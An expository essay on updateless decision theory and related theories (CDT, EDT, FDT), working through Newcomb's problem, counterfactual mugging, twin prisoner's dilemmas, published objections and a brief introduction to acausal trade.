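# Updateless decision theory and acausal influence between agents

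## What does an updateless agent do differently?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In most theories of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs based on the evidence, then takes the act that looks best given those beliefs. An updateless agent does not revise its beliefs before choosing. It uses its prior, the probabilities it held before the evidence arrived, to choose the policy with the highest expected value. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and the agent follows its chosen policy whatever it observes.

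An updateless agent usually acts the same way as an agent that updates on what it learns. They act differently when something in the world depends on what the agent would do in a given situation, typically because someone has predicted it. In those cases, an updateless agent will sometimes pay money even though, given everything it now knows, it will get nothing in return. People who work on the theory still disagree about whether this is a mistake.

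### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Under all the main rival decision theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, says the theories disagree about how to define expected utility, specifically about what an agent may hold fixed when it imagines performing different acts.

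Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected utility when the act is treated as evidence about the world. EDT is often summarized as choosing the act the agent would be happiest to learn it had performed.

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected one-boxing, or left it empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now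 can change what is in the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) calculate the expected payoffs for EDT and CDT agents in *Functional Decision Theory*. An EDT agent treats one-boxing as evidence that box B is full, so it values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It treats two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty, so it values two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes. A CDT agent assigns a probability *p* to box B already being full, and *p* is the same whichever act it performs. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

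One-boxers point to the results: if two-boxers are so rational, why aren't they rich? Causal theorists answer, in a comparison that Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, reports, that the predictor is simply paying people to be irrational, much as someone might pay people to believe that the sky is green. They also have a case of their own. Suppose that an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A plain EDT agent still avoids smoking, because taking it up would be bad news about the lesion, and so it gives up a pleasure for no benefit at all. (Some refined versions of EDT escape this result, but they tend to two-box in Newcomb's problem as well.)

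### A coin toss that divides an agent from its earlier self

CDT and EDT agents disagree about what it means to suppose an act, but both update their beliefs on what they have seen before they compare acts. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) devised a case in which this updating costs them money.

Omega, the forum's stock name for a powerful, perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Omega then appears, explains all this, and adds that the coin has already landed heads. It would like its $100. (In Nesov's original the agent pays on tails and the prize is $10,000. The smaller prize changes the sums and nothing else.)

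Before the toss, the value of being an agent that pays is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

and the value of being an agent that refuses is zero. After the toss, an agent that has updated on heads gives tails a probability of zero. The $1,000 drops out of the calculation, paying is worth −$100, and refusing is worth nothing. CDT and EDT agents both refuse, and both would have wanted, earlier, to be the kind of agent that pays.

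This is called dynamic inconsistency. Given the chance to commit early, the agent would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. The agent violates an ideal stated in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a philosopher's blog post: a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. An EDT agent could rationally choose the plan "pay on heads" before the toss but could not rationally carry it out afterward.

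Dynamic inconsistency is familiar from behavioural economics. LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) compares the mugging with hyperbolic discounting, in which someone finds $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, but much prefers the $200 when both dates are a year further off. That person's relative valuations change as the dates approach. In the mugging, the agent's values stay the same and it only gains true information, so the inconsistency is harder to dismiss as a quirk of taste.

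The timing of a commitment offer matters more for CDT than for EDT. In the wiki article's version, Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent. A CDT agent offered a binding commitment before the scan accepts, because committing will cause the scan to show an agent that pays. After the scan but before the coin is revealed, it declines, because it can no longer change the scan. An EDT agent accepts at both times, provided that it sees its decision as correlated with the simulation, and refuses only once it has seen heads. The standard result also assumes that the agent doesn't take seriously the chance that it is itself the simulation Omega is running to make its prediction, since an agent that does may pay under either CDT or EDT.

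An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega, which makes paying the $100 cheaper than refusing. By the figures above, such a contract would be worth up to $450 to the agent. But Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so only its way of reasoning can make it pay.

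### Wei Dai's formulation

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) set out to build an algorithm that pays without needing a contract. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, *S*, and a string of bits, *X*, that encodes all of its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must decide which output string, *Y*, to return.

Dai asks what follows from *S* returning *Y* on input *X* rather than some other string *Z*, starting with the consequences inside abstract computations. Any program that runs *S* as a subroutine on input *X* gets *Y* back, and someone who knows the rest of that program can trace what happens next. There are also consequences for programs that never run *S* but run a different subroutine, *S′*, that always gives the same output. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, then logically *S′* must too.

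Dai treats the universe as a program that contains *S*, so preferences about the universe become preferences about how the program runs. An agent that doesn't know which universe it lives in has a list of candidate programs, *P₁*, *P₂* and so on. Its utility function is defined over their execution histories, *E₁*, *E₂* and so on, which are complete records of what each program does when it runs.

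For each candidate output *Y*, a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" assigns a probability to every combination of execution histories, assuming that *S* returns *Y* on input *X*. The agent multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination, adds up the results for each *Y*, and returns the *Y* with the highest total. Dai acknowledged that nobody knew how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, which the subroutine is assumed to do, or how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

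Dai's world program for the mugging takes only a few lines of code. It starts the agent with a balance of $100 and takes the result of the coin flip as its argument. On heads, it runs *S* on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if the output is "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction routine on *S* and adds the prize if the routine returns "give $100". Suppose the agent receives the input "heads", the prize is $1,000 and the predictor is perfect. The output "give $100" leaves a balance of $0 in the heads run and $1,100 in the tails run, an average of $550. Refusing leaves $100 in both. The difference is $450, as before, so the agent pays.

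The agent keeps the tails run in its calculation after receiving the input "heads". That input only determines which of its outputs the agent is now choosing. Dai notes that the agent can ignore a world program that never runs *S* on the given input and has no logical connection to the output, since that program contributes the same amount to every option. The agent doesn't need to set the program's probability to zero and rescale the rest. The tails run stays in the sum because it is connected to the output through Omega's prediction.

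Omega's predictions need not be perfect either. Let *q* be the probability that Omega predicts payment when the agent would pay, and *r* the probability that it predicts payment when the agent would refuse. On average, paying gains 0.5 × $1,000 × (*q* − *r*) and costs 0.5 × $100, so it has a positive expected value whenever *q* − *r* is above 0.1. A predictor that is right 56% of the time about both kinds of agent is accurate enough.

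An updateless agent still responds to evidence, as Dai showed with a second example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. A Bayesian who revises probabilities after each draw would give the same answer. The updateless agent gives it because it chose a policy in which the answer depends on the draws so far. It uses observations to select actions, but not to reweight the worlds it cares about.

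### From single outputs to whole policies

The 2009 version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses an output only for the input it has received. *Updateless Decision Theory* recounts that Dai later noticed such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose Omega tells an agent that it has just copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without any contact with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

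To evaluate output A, copy 1, which runs UDT 1.0, has to work out what returning A on input 1 implies about the output on input 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options appear to be worth $10. Either way, the agent has no reason to prefer one option, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

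A UDT 1.0 agent could still succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to hold that the output on input 2 is B regardless, but there is no basis for that belief in the theory. The same problem can arise without literal copies. Suppose a person with amnesia wakes on two different days, first in a red room and then in a blue one, and wins a prize only for pressing a different button in each room.

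In UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, the agent compares whole policies before considering its input. In the copying game there are four: A on both inputs, B on both, A on 1 and B on 2, or B on 1 and A on 2. The last two are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, say in favour of A on 1 and B on 2. Each copy then looks up its own number and acts. The wiki article gives a variant in which the two outputs should match. Someone shows the agent one side of a coin and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. A UDT 1.0 agent can get stuck choosing $10, depending on its prior, while a UDT 1.1 agent always takes the $20.

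McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions in symbols. With slightly different letters, UDT 1.1 comes to this:

π\* = argmax over π in Π of Σ_E *M*(π, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

and, on receiving the observation *x*, perform π\*(*x*).

Here π is a policy, and Π is the set of all policies that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing. *E* is a combination of execution histories, one for each world program on the agent's list, and Σ_E sums over all such combinations. *U*(*E*) is the utility the agent assigns to *E*. *M*(π, *E*) is the agent's prior probability that the worlds would run as *E* if its algorithm implemented π. For each policy, these probabilities add up to 1. "Argmax" picks out the policy with the largest sum, which is called π\*, and π\*(*x*) is the action that π\* assigns to the observation *x*.

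The first line does not include the observation *x*, so in principle the agent could do the whole calculation before observing anything, store the result, and never compute another expected utility. The difficulty is in defining *M*, which must assign probabilities to what would happen if an algorithm implemented a policy that it may not in fact implement. Neither Dai nor McAllister defines how *M* does this.

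Dai sketched a further version, UDT 2, in a 2011 email reposted as Dai (2019), *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In this version, the agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to compute before doing so. Dai never formulated it precisely and, when reposting the email, wrote of being "not very happy with it".

### Where the neighbouring theories sit

UDT is closely related to two other theories. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory represents the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation that other parts of the world may also be running. In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including inside a predictor's model of the agent.

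*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories by whether the agent updates and by how it supposes that it makes a choice. An agent that updates evaluates an act given what it has observed, while an updateless agent evaluates a whole policy without conditioning on any observation. An evidential agent conditions on its choice as it would on news, so its beliefs about everything correlated with the choice change too. A causal agent supposes an intervention that sets its choice, so only the choice's physical effects change. A functional agent supposes an intervention that sets the output of an algorithm, so everything that depends logically on that output changes too.

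A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent separates the rows. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that box B is full. The agent looks and sees the million in box B.

| Theory | Updates on observations? | Kind of supposition | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
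| EDT | Yes | Evidential | One-box | Two-box |
| CDT | Yes | Causal | Two-box | Two-box |
| Updateful FDT | Yes | Functional | One-box | Two-box |
| Updateless EDT | No | Evidential | One-box | One-box |
| Updateless CDT | No | Causal | One-box | One-box |
| FDT | No | Functional | One-box | One-box |

In the last column, the answer depends entirely on whether the agent updates. Even an updateless agent with an ordinary causal picture of the world leaves the $1,000 behind, because it chooses a policy, and that policy physically affects the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues are therefore right to separate FDT's behaviour with the transparent boxes from functional supposition, its unusual notion of dependence, although it is easy to credit one to the other. Functional supposition does matter in other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, where an updateless CDT agent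 defects and an FDT agent cooperates.

UDT belongs in the updateless half of the table, but whether it belongs in the evidential or functional column is disputed. Dai intended it to be evidential, with the agent conditioning on its algorithm having a certain output. MacDermott and colleagues note that UDT seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem, and they prefer to class it as functional. AlephNeil (2010) explains this difference in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* Dai's agent imagines itself in full control of its own source code, so it disregards the idea that a lesion has already determined part of that code, and it smokes. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition, so the dispute can't be settled by comparing equations.

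As in UDT 1.0, the agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT uses its observation to identify which output of its decision function it is setting, but doesn't condition on the observation. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, and MacDermott and colleagues adopt that version. Read this way, FDT is nearly the same theory as UDT 1.1, apart from how the two handle the supposition that the agent chooses a given policy.

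On the usual reading, timeless decision theory conditions on what the agent has seen, so a timeless agent that has seen heads refuses Omega's request. That would put the theory near updateful FDT, a position that MacDermott and colleagues believed was new to the literature.

### Paying for a world that did not happen

The main objection to UDT requires no theory. The agent knows that the coin landed heads and that the $1,000 is part of a course of events that didn't occur, so if it pays, it gives up real money for the sake of a world it knows isn't real. Nesov deliberately ruled out the other obvious reasons to pay. Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to build, and the payment will change nothing else in reality.

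Defenders of UDT reply with an argument from prior commitment. Everyone in the dispute accepts that an agent offered a binding contract early enough should sign it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in discussing the transparent boxes, that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had committed. Contracts take foresight and cost money, but an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act gets the same results without one. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the expected payoffs in the transparent game. An agent that two-boxes on seeing the million can expect about $11,000, because it will almost always find box B empty. An agent that reliably leaves the $1,000 beside a full box can expect $990,010.

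The argument that updateless agents end up richer is a good one for the transparent boxes but weaker for the mugging. An agent disposed to leave the $1,000 behind nearly always sees a million dollars and takes it home. An agent disposed to pay Omega loses $100 if the coin lands heads and gets nothing back. Payers do better only on average. Of a thousand agents who would pay, about five hundred lose $100 and about five hundred gain $1,000, while a thousand refusers get nothing. Someone who knows she is among the five hundred who lose can accept these figures and still ask why the average should determine what she does now.

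A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging is a stronger argument against CDT than against updating. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents that would pay either way are certain to end up with $900, so this version has no unlucky payers. A CDT agent refuses because handing over $100 doesn't cause the prize, and it is certain to end up with nothing. But an EDT agent may well pay even after updating on the coin, since its paying on heads is good evidence that it would have paid on tails.

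Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and Joyce hold that it can be rational to want to bind oneself now and to want to break free later. On this view, the agent is answering a different question at each time, and the answers need not match. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct when its followers would drop it for future problems as soon as they could. Barnett, who defends an updateless form of CDT, grants that refusing to condition on observations is counterintuitive but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

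Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega also depends on its prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* showed this by inventing No-mega, who rewards exactly the people who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability of meeting Omega, and suppose No-mega's reward is also $1,000. A policy of paying Omega is worth $450 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $1,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. Once Omega is standing in front of them, most people would consider No-mega far less likely than Omega, but an updateless agent has to use the odds it gave before either appeared.

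This lends some support to a more modest reading of UDT as loyalty to one's past self. Another commenter on Nesov's post explains "updateless" in nearly those terms, as acting the way your past self would have committed you to act in your present situation. *Updateless Decision Theory* likewise describes an agent that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make. This reading explains how someone can believe the coin landed heads and still pay, just as people keep promises they know no longer benefit them.

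It also exposes a weak point, because the agent never promised to pay. Its past self had never heard of Omega, so the agent is being loyal to a bargain it would have made if it had thought of it. An agent that cares only about what happens from now on has no evident reason to honour such a bargain, and calling it irrational for refusing assumes the point in dispute. AlephNeil gives a different reason to pay, which is that all the outcomes of a chance event occur in parallel, so the winner on tails is as real as the payer on heads. Nesov had already ruled this out for the original problem by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches.

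A comment beneath *Towards a New Decision Theory* extends the idea of loyalty to a time before the agent existed. It proposes that an AI do whatever its creator would have entered for the present input in a giant lookup table, given unlimited time to fill one in. Such an AI pays Omega, because "give $100" was the better entry when the creator wrote the code. Another commenter jokingly called this "pass the buck" decision theory, but an agent that defers to an earlier point of view does have to pick one, and the choice affects what it does. If Omega had used a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent would have to defer to a self that had not yet worked out the digit in order to pay.

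## Can a choice influence an agent it has no contact with?

Omega's prediction depends on what an agent would choose because Omega has studied the agent. Two copies of one program can match each other just as closely without either having studied the other. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, run in separate sealed rooms with identical inputs. Each copy knows the set-up, cares only about its own payoff, and must choose once whether to cooperate or defect. No signal can pass between the rooms until both have chosen.

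The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Because the copies are exact, only the two outcomes in which they act alike can happen. The theories disagree about whether the agent should use this fact when it compares its options.

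### How each theory handles the twin

A CDT agent gives some probability *p* to its twin cooperating. It keeps *p* the same for both acts, since neither act can affect the twin. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is. The twin does the same calculation, so both defect and get 1.

An EDT agent asks what it should expect given each act. It can be certain that its twin makes the same choice, so it cooperates, because cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

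An FDT agent also cooperates, but it reasons about its decision function. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the agent notices that it and its twin are following the same course of reasoning, and asks how that reasoning should conclude. The agent gets 2 if the reasoning ends in cooperation, because both copies then cooperate, and 1 if it ends in defection.

A UDT agent compares policies from its prior. Both copies receive the same input, so any policy gives them the same act. In Dai's terms, the world is a program that calls the agent's algorithm twice on one input and gives a payoff of 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". Updatelessness makes no difference here, because the agent has seen nothing it could decline to update on, and an updateless CDT agent still defects. The UDT agent cooperates because Dai also assumes that an algorithm returns the same output everywhere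 it runs on the same input.

### Three meanings of "influence"

The statement that an agent's choice influences its twin could mean three things: that the choice is evidence of what the twin does, that both choices are outputs of one computation, or that the agent causes the twin's choice. With exact twins, the first two claims are plainly true. It is easy to mistake either of them for the third, which is the one in dispute.

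An EDT agent can have reason to cooperate with its twin just because its choice is evidence of what the twin will choose. Under FDT, and under UDT as Dai described it, the two choices must come from a shared computation. A CDT agent would cooperate only if its act caused the twin's, and it believes that none of its acts would. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same distinctions in terms of correlation. CDT counts only causal correlations, EDT counts all correlations, and FDT counts only those that would differ if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

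A choice can be evidence about something without sharing a computation with it. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is evidence of cancer, but the lesion doesn't compute anything about the smoker's decision, so FDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that even a causal theorist should accept. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, because the commitment would lead her to predict one-boxing. It would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because that would not affect the lesion.

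Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both subjunctively depend on it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) base their version of FDT on the same notion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The calculator example shows that an agent can infer one output from the other, but not that either calculator controls the other. Yudkowsky and Soares blur this distinction a little when they have the FDT agent ask which output of its procedure "causes the best outcome". The supposed cause there is the output of a mathematical function, and nobody has a worked-out theory of what would follow if that output were different.

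### The case for control without causation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an agent really can control things it doesn't cause. His main example is two exact copies of an agent, light-years apart, each in a room with a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes on its board also appears on the other board, because the other copy writes the same thing. A copy offered ten million dollars to make the two boards differ would fail, however inventive it was. Carlsmith says that, for practical purposes, each copy can therefore write on the other's board.

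On this view, a CDT agent uses the wrong expected values. If it starts out 99% sure that its twin will defect, it values cooperating at 0.02 and defecting at 1.02. But an agent that cooperates with an exact twin should expect 2, and it knows this while it is calculating. The argument doesn't depend on a predictor who rewards odd behaviour or a promise made in advance, and it works just as well after the agent is copied as before.

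An obvious objection is that the twin's choice was settled long ago. Carlsmith's answer draws on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. Suppose the programmer made the copies on Monday and they choose on Friday. Monday's stored state and the rules for running it already determine Friday's output. According to a traditional argument against free will, nobody can choose what Monday's state leads to, so nobody is free on Friday. Carlsmith reasons in the opposite direction that if the agent is free on Friday, and only one choice fits Monday's state, then the agent does in some sense choose what Monday's state leads to. To check what it leads to, someone could run an untouched copy of Monday's file the following week and see it make the same choice.

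Carlsmith doesn't think this changes the past. What happened on Monday doesn't become something different because of what happens on Friday. But in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that sense either, and people still say they control some of it.

I think this is a good answer to the worry about fixed facts, but it proves less than the whiteboards suggest.

Ordinary control runs one way, but the relation between the twins is symmetrical, so the other copy has as good a claim to be controlling the agent as the agent has to be controlling it. Carlsmith accepts this symmetry and treats both copies as free. "Control" here can therefore only mean that each copy can settle what both do by deciding what to do itself.

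### The case against

A causal theorist can grant every fact about the whiteboards and still defect, because whatever the twin does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) repeats an illustration that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend can see the hidden facts but isn't allowed to speak. A friend looking into the twin's room would want the agent to defect whether she saw the twin cooperating or defecting. On this argument, the agent should defect because it already knows what she would advise.

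But the twin can imagine a friend too, so both copies follow their friends' unspoken advice and both get 1. The advice is good if the twin's act would have stayed the same had the agent acted differently, and defenders of cooperation deny that it would have.

Causal theorists also point out that correlation isn't control. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle up to "fair" doesn't clear the sky. This is a strong objection to plain EDT, but it is weaker in the case of exact twins. Pushing the needle breaks the correlation between barometer and weather, whereas no decision the agent makes can break its correlation with its twin. Only outside interference could do that, such as a technician reaching into one room and pressing the button. CDT evaluates the agent's choice as if it were the technician's intervention, while FDT evaluates it as a result of the program that both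 twins are running.

The two sides agree about what will happen in the rooms but disagree about what the agent may hold fixed while it deliberates, and more facts about the twins won't settle that disagreement.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls the theory's advice "insane" in several cases, including the twin's dilemma. In another case, a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless they pay $1, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, because blackmailers who can predict a refusal rarely attempt blackmail. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement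 from neutral premises.

FDT's defenders usually answer that their agents end up better off. Schwarz finds this unclear, because a person who has already received the threat does far better by paying. FDT agents do better only if you also count the threats they never receive, and even then someone might set out to punish people for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair. They consider a problem fair if it depends only on what agents decide or would decide, and unfair if it rewards or punishes them for how they decide. But as MacAskill notes, they can't yet define the class of fair problems.

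Schwarz's most original case is called Procreation. Someone is sure that having children would make them miserable, but they would still value existing. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having children, which makes them miserable. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a better life. A defender could reply that this comparison leaves out the people who were never born because their fathers followed a different rule. Anyone who rejected this reply in the blackmail case will reject it here.

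Schwarz also suggests getting cooperation by changing what the agents care about. Suppose each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is now better whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent cooperates. Caring slightly more than half as much about its twin as about itself would be enough, since cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its twin's by 2. This is a sensible suggestion for anyone building agents that will meet other agents, but it doesn't answer the original question of what two selfish twins should do.

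### MacAskill's objections to FDT

MacAskill's best-known case, Bomb, has two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in Left because she predicted the agent would take Right, and she wrote a note saying so. FDT tells the agent to take Left. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result.

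Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, replied beneath the post that UDT is optimal by the prior that defines the problem. Demski thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Almost every agent with a policy of taking Left finds no bomb there and saves $100. By that standard, the policy is worth adopting unless the agent would pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning to death. Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, an agent that sees a bomb knows the predictor has made her rare mistake, and under UDT it should take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) settles this by stating that the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

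Even in the repaired version, Bomb is mostly an argument against being updateless, because an FDT agent that updated on seeing the bomb would take Right. It therefore doesn't apply to the twins, who have observed nothing about each other.

MacAskill's other objections do concern the shared computation. Predictors rarely need to run anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by asking people where they come from. FDT would treat the link between nationality and choice as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most possible versions of Newcomb's problem are like this. Demski suggested that FDT could simply accept the result. MacAskill replies that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

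It is also unclear what counts as a prediction. If a physical condition inclines people to take one box and also mechanically causes money to be put in it, FDT says to take both. If a person instead observes the condition and puts the money in because of it, FDT presumably says to take one. MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice could depend on this difference, especially as the observer could be made gradually simpler until she was hardly predicting at all.

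Finally, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. A foreign calculator, for example, might put a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function if it is the local way of writing a positive number. Demski replies that other theories face related problems once the agent is itself a program that can prove things about its own actions. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor, from which one-boxing follows, but MacAskill questions whether such dependence exists.

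These objections are strongest when the two systems differ. With exact twins, any interpretation of one program's symbols applies equally to the other, so the ambiguity in the calculator example does not arise. How far the argument extends to inexact copies is a separate question.

### Two models of Newcomb's problem from 2026

Two papers from 2026 try to make progress by specifying how the predictor succeeds. Neal, a statistician, starts with predictors that could exist now. Such a predictor sorts people into categories, using information such as their education or bowling scores, and predicts whatever people in that category usually do. With the usual sums of money, the predictor's accuracy only has to exceed 50.05% for EDT to recommend taking one box.

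Neal argues that people should take both boxes from this predictor, and supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people in the population do. Each participant knows that 80% of the population chooses the same way, but not which way. Someone who takes one box should therefore be 80% confident that the opaque box is full, and someone who takes both should be 80% confident that it is empty. But its contents are the same for everyone, so the people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than the people who take one, and the usual taunt that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

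Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to make near-perfect predictions. The participant then can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. If they give each possibility a probability of one half, taking one box has an expected causal benefit of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even CDT recommends it. The calculation assumes the simulated person wants the real one to get the money.

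Neal groups the prisoner's dilemma with the impersonal problem and recommends defecting. When people from one population are paired at random, defectors do better on average than cooperators, even though each person's choice is some evidence about the other's. That seems right for two people who only have similar backgrounds, and FDT would agree, since a similar background isn't a shared computation. The argument doesn't carry over to exact twins, because in a population of exact pairs every cooperator meets a cooperator and gets 2, while every defector meets a defector and gets 1. Neal sets aside artificial agents with perfect duplicates as an interesting but different problem.

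Neal's argument from simulation doesn't give selfish CDT twins a reason to cooperate either. A simulated participant's choice causes the money to go into the box, but neither twin's choice causes the other's, so a selfish CDT agent defects even if it doesn't know which twin it is. It would cooperate if it cared enough about the other copy, but that is Schwarz's remedy again.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes Newcomb's problem as a set of structural equations, in which each variable is a function of the variables that directly cause it. The agent's act has no effect on the prediction, because the prediction comes earlier. But the agent's decision theory can affect both the act and the prediction, for instance if the theory shows in their brain activity or body language. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should want everyone to follow.

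Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and Δ the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT agents gain *x* by taking both boxes but lose *z*Δ on average through less favorable predictions, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than *x*/*z*. If the sums are $1,000 and $1,000,000, Δ must be below 0.1 percentage points.

Sjölander's agents act independently of one another, but the idea extends to the twins. A programmer who installs a decision theory before making the copies causes both of their choices. Installing one that cooperates will get 2 for each copy without any acausal influence. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that a copy that finds itself running CDT should defect. MacAskill similarly holds that defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. The model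 explains why a designer would want cooperative twins, but it doesn't settle whether a twin that is already deliberating controls anything outside its own room.

### Trade between strangers

Some people extend the argument to agents that aren't copies and have never encountered each other. In acausal trade, each of two agents does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. They can't communicate, and each may know only by inference that the other exists. *Acausal Trade* (2025), an article on LessWrong's wiki, traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", in which players expect others who reason as they do to reach the same conclusion. In one of Hofstadter's games, each of twenty strangers can ask for a billion dollars, but gets it only if nobody else asks. If they all reason alike, each does best by asking with a probability of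 one in twenty, and somebody then wins about 38% of the time.

In the wiki article's example of trade, one agent values time and another values space. Either could find itself in a universe rich in what the other wants. Suppose an agent in such a universe can produce either 1 unit of value for itself or 10 for the other. If both help, each gets 10, and if neither does, each gets 1. An agent that refuses while the other helps gets 11, and the helper gets nothing. The payoffs rank in the same order as the twins', but the agents have different goals and perhaps different designs.

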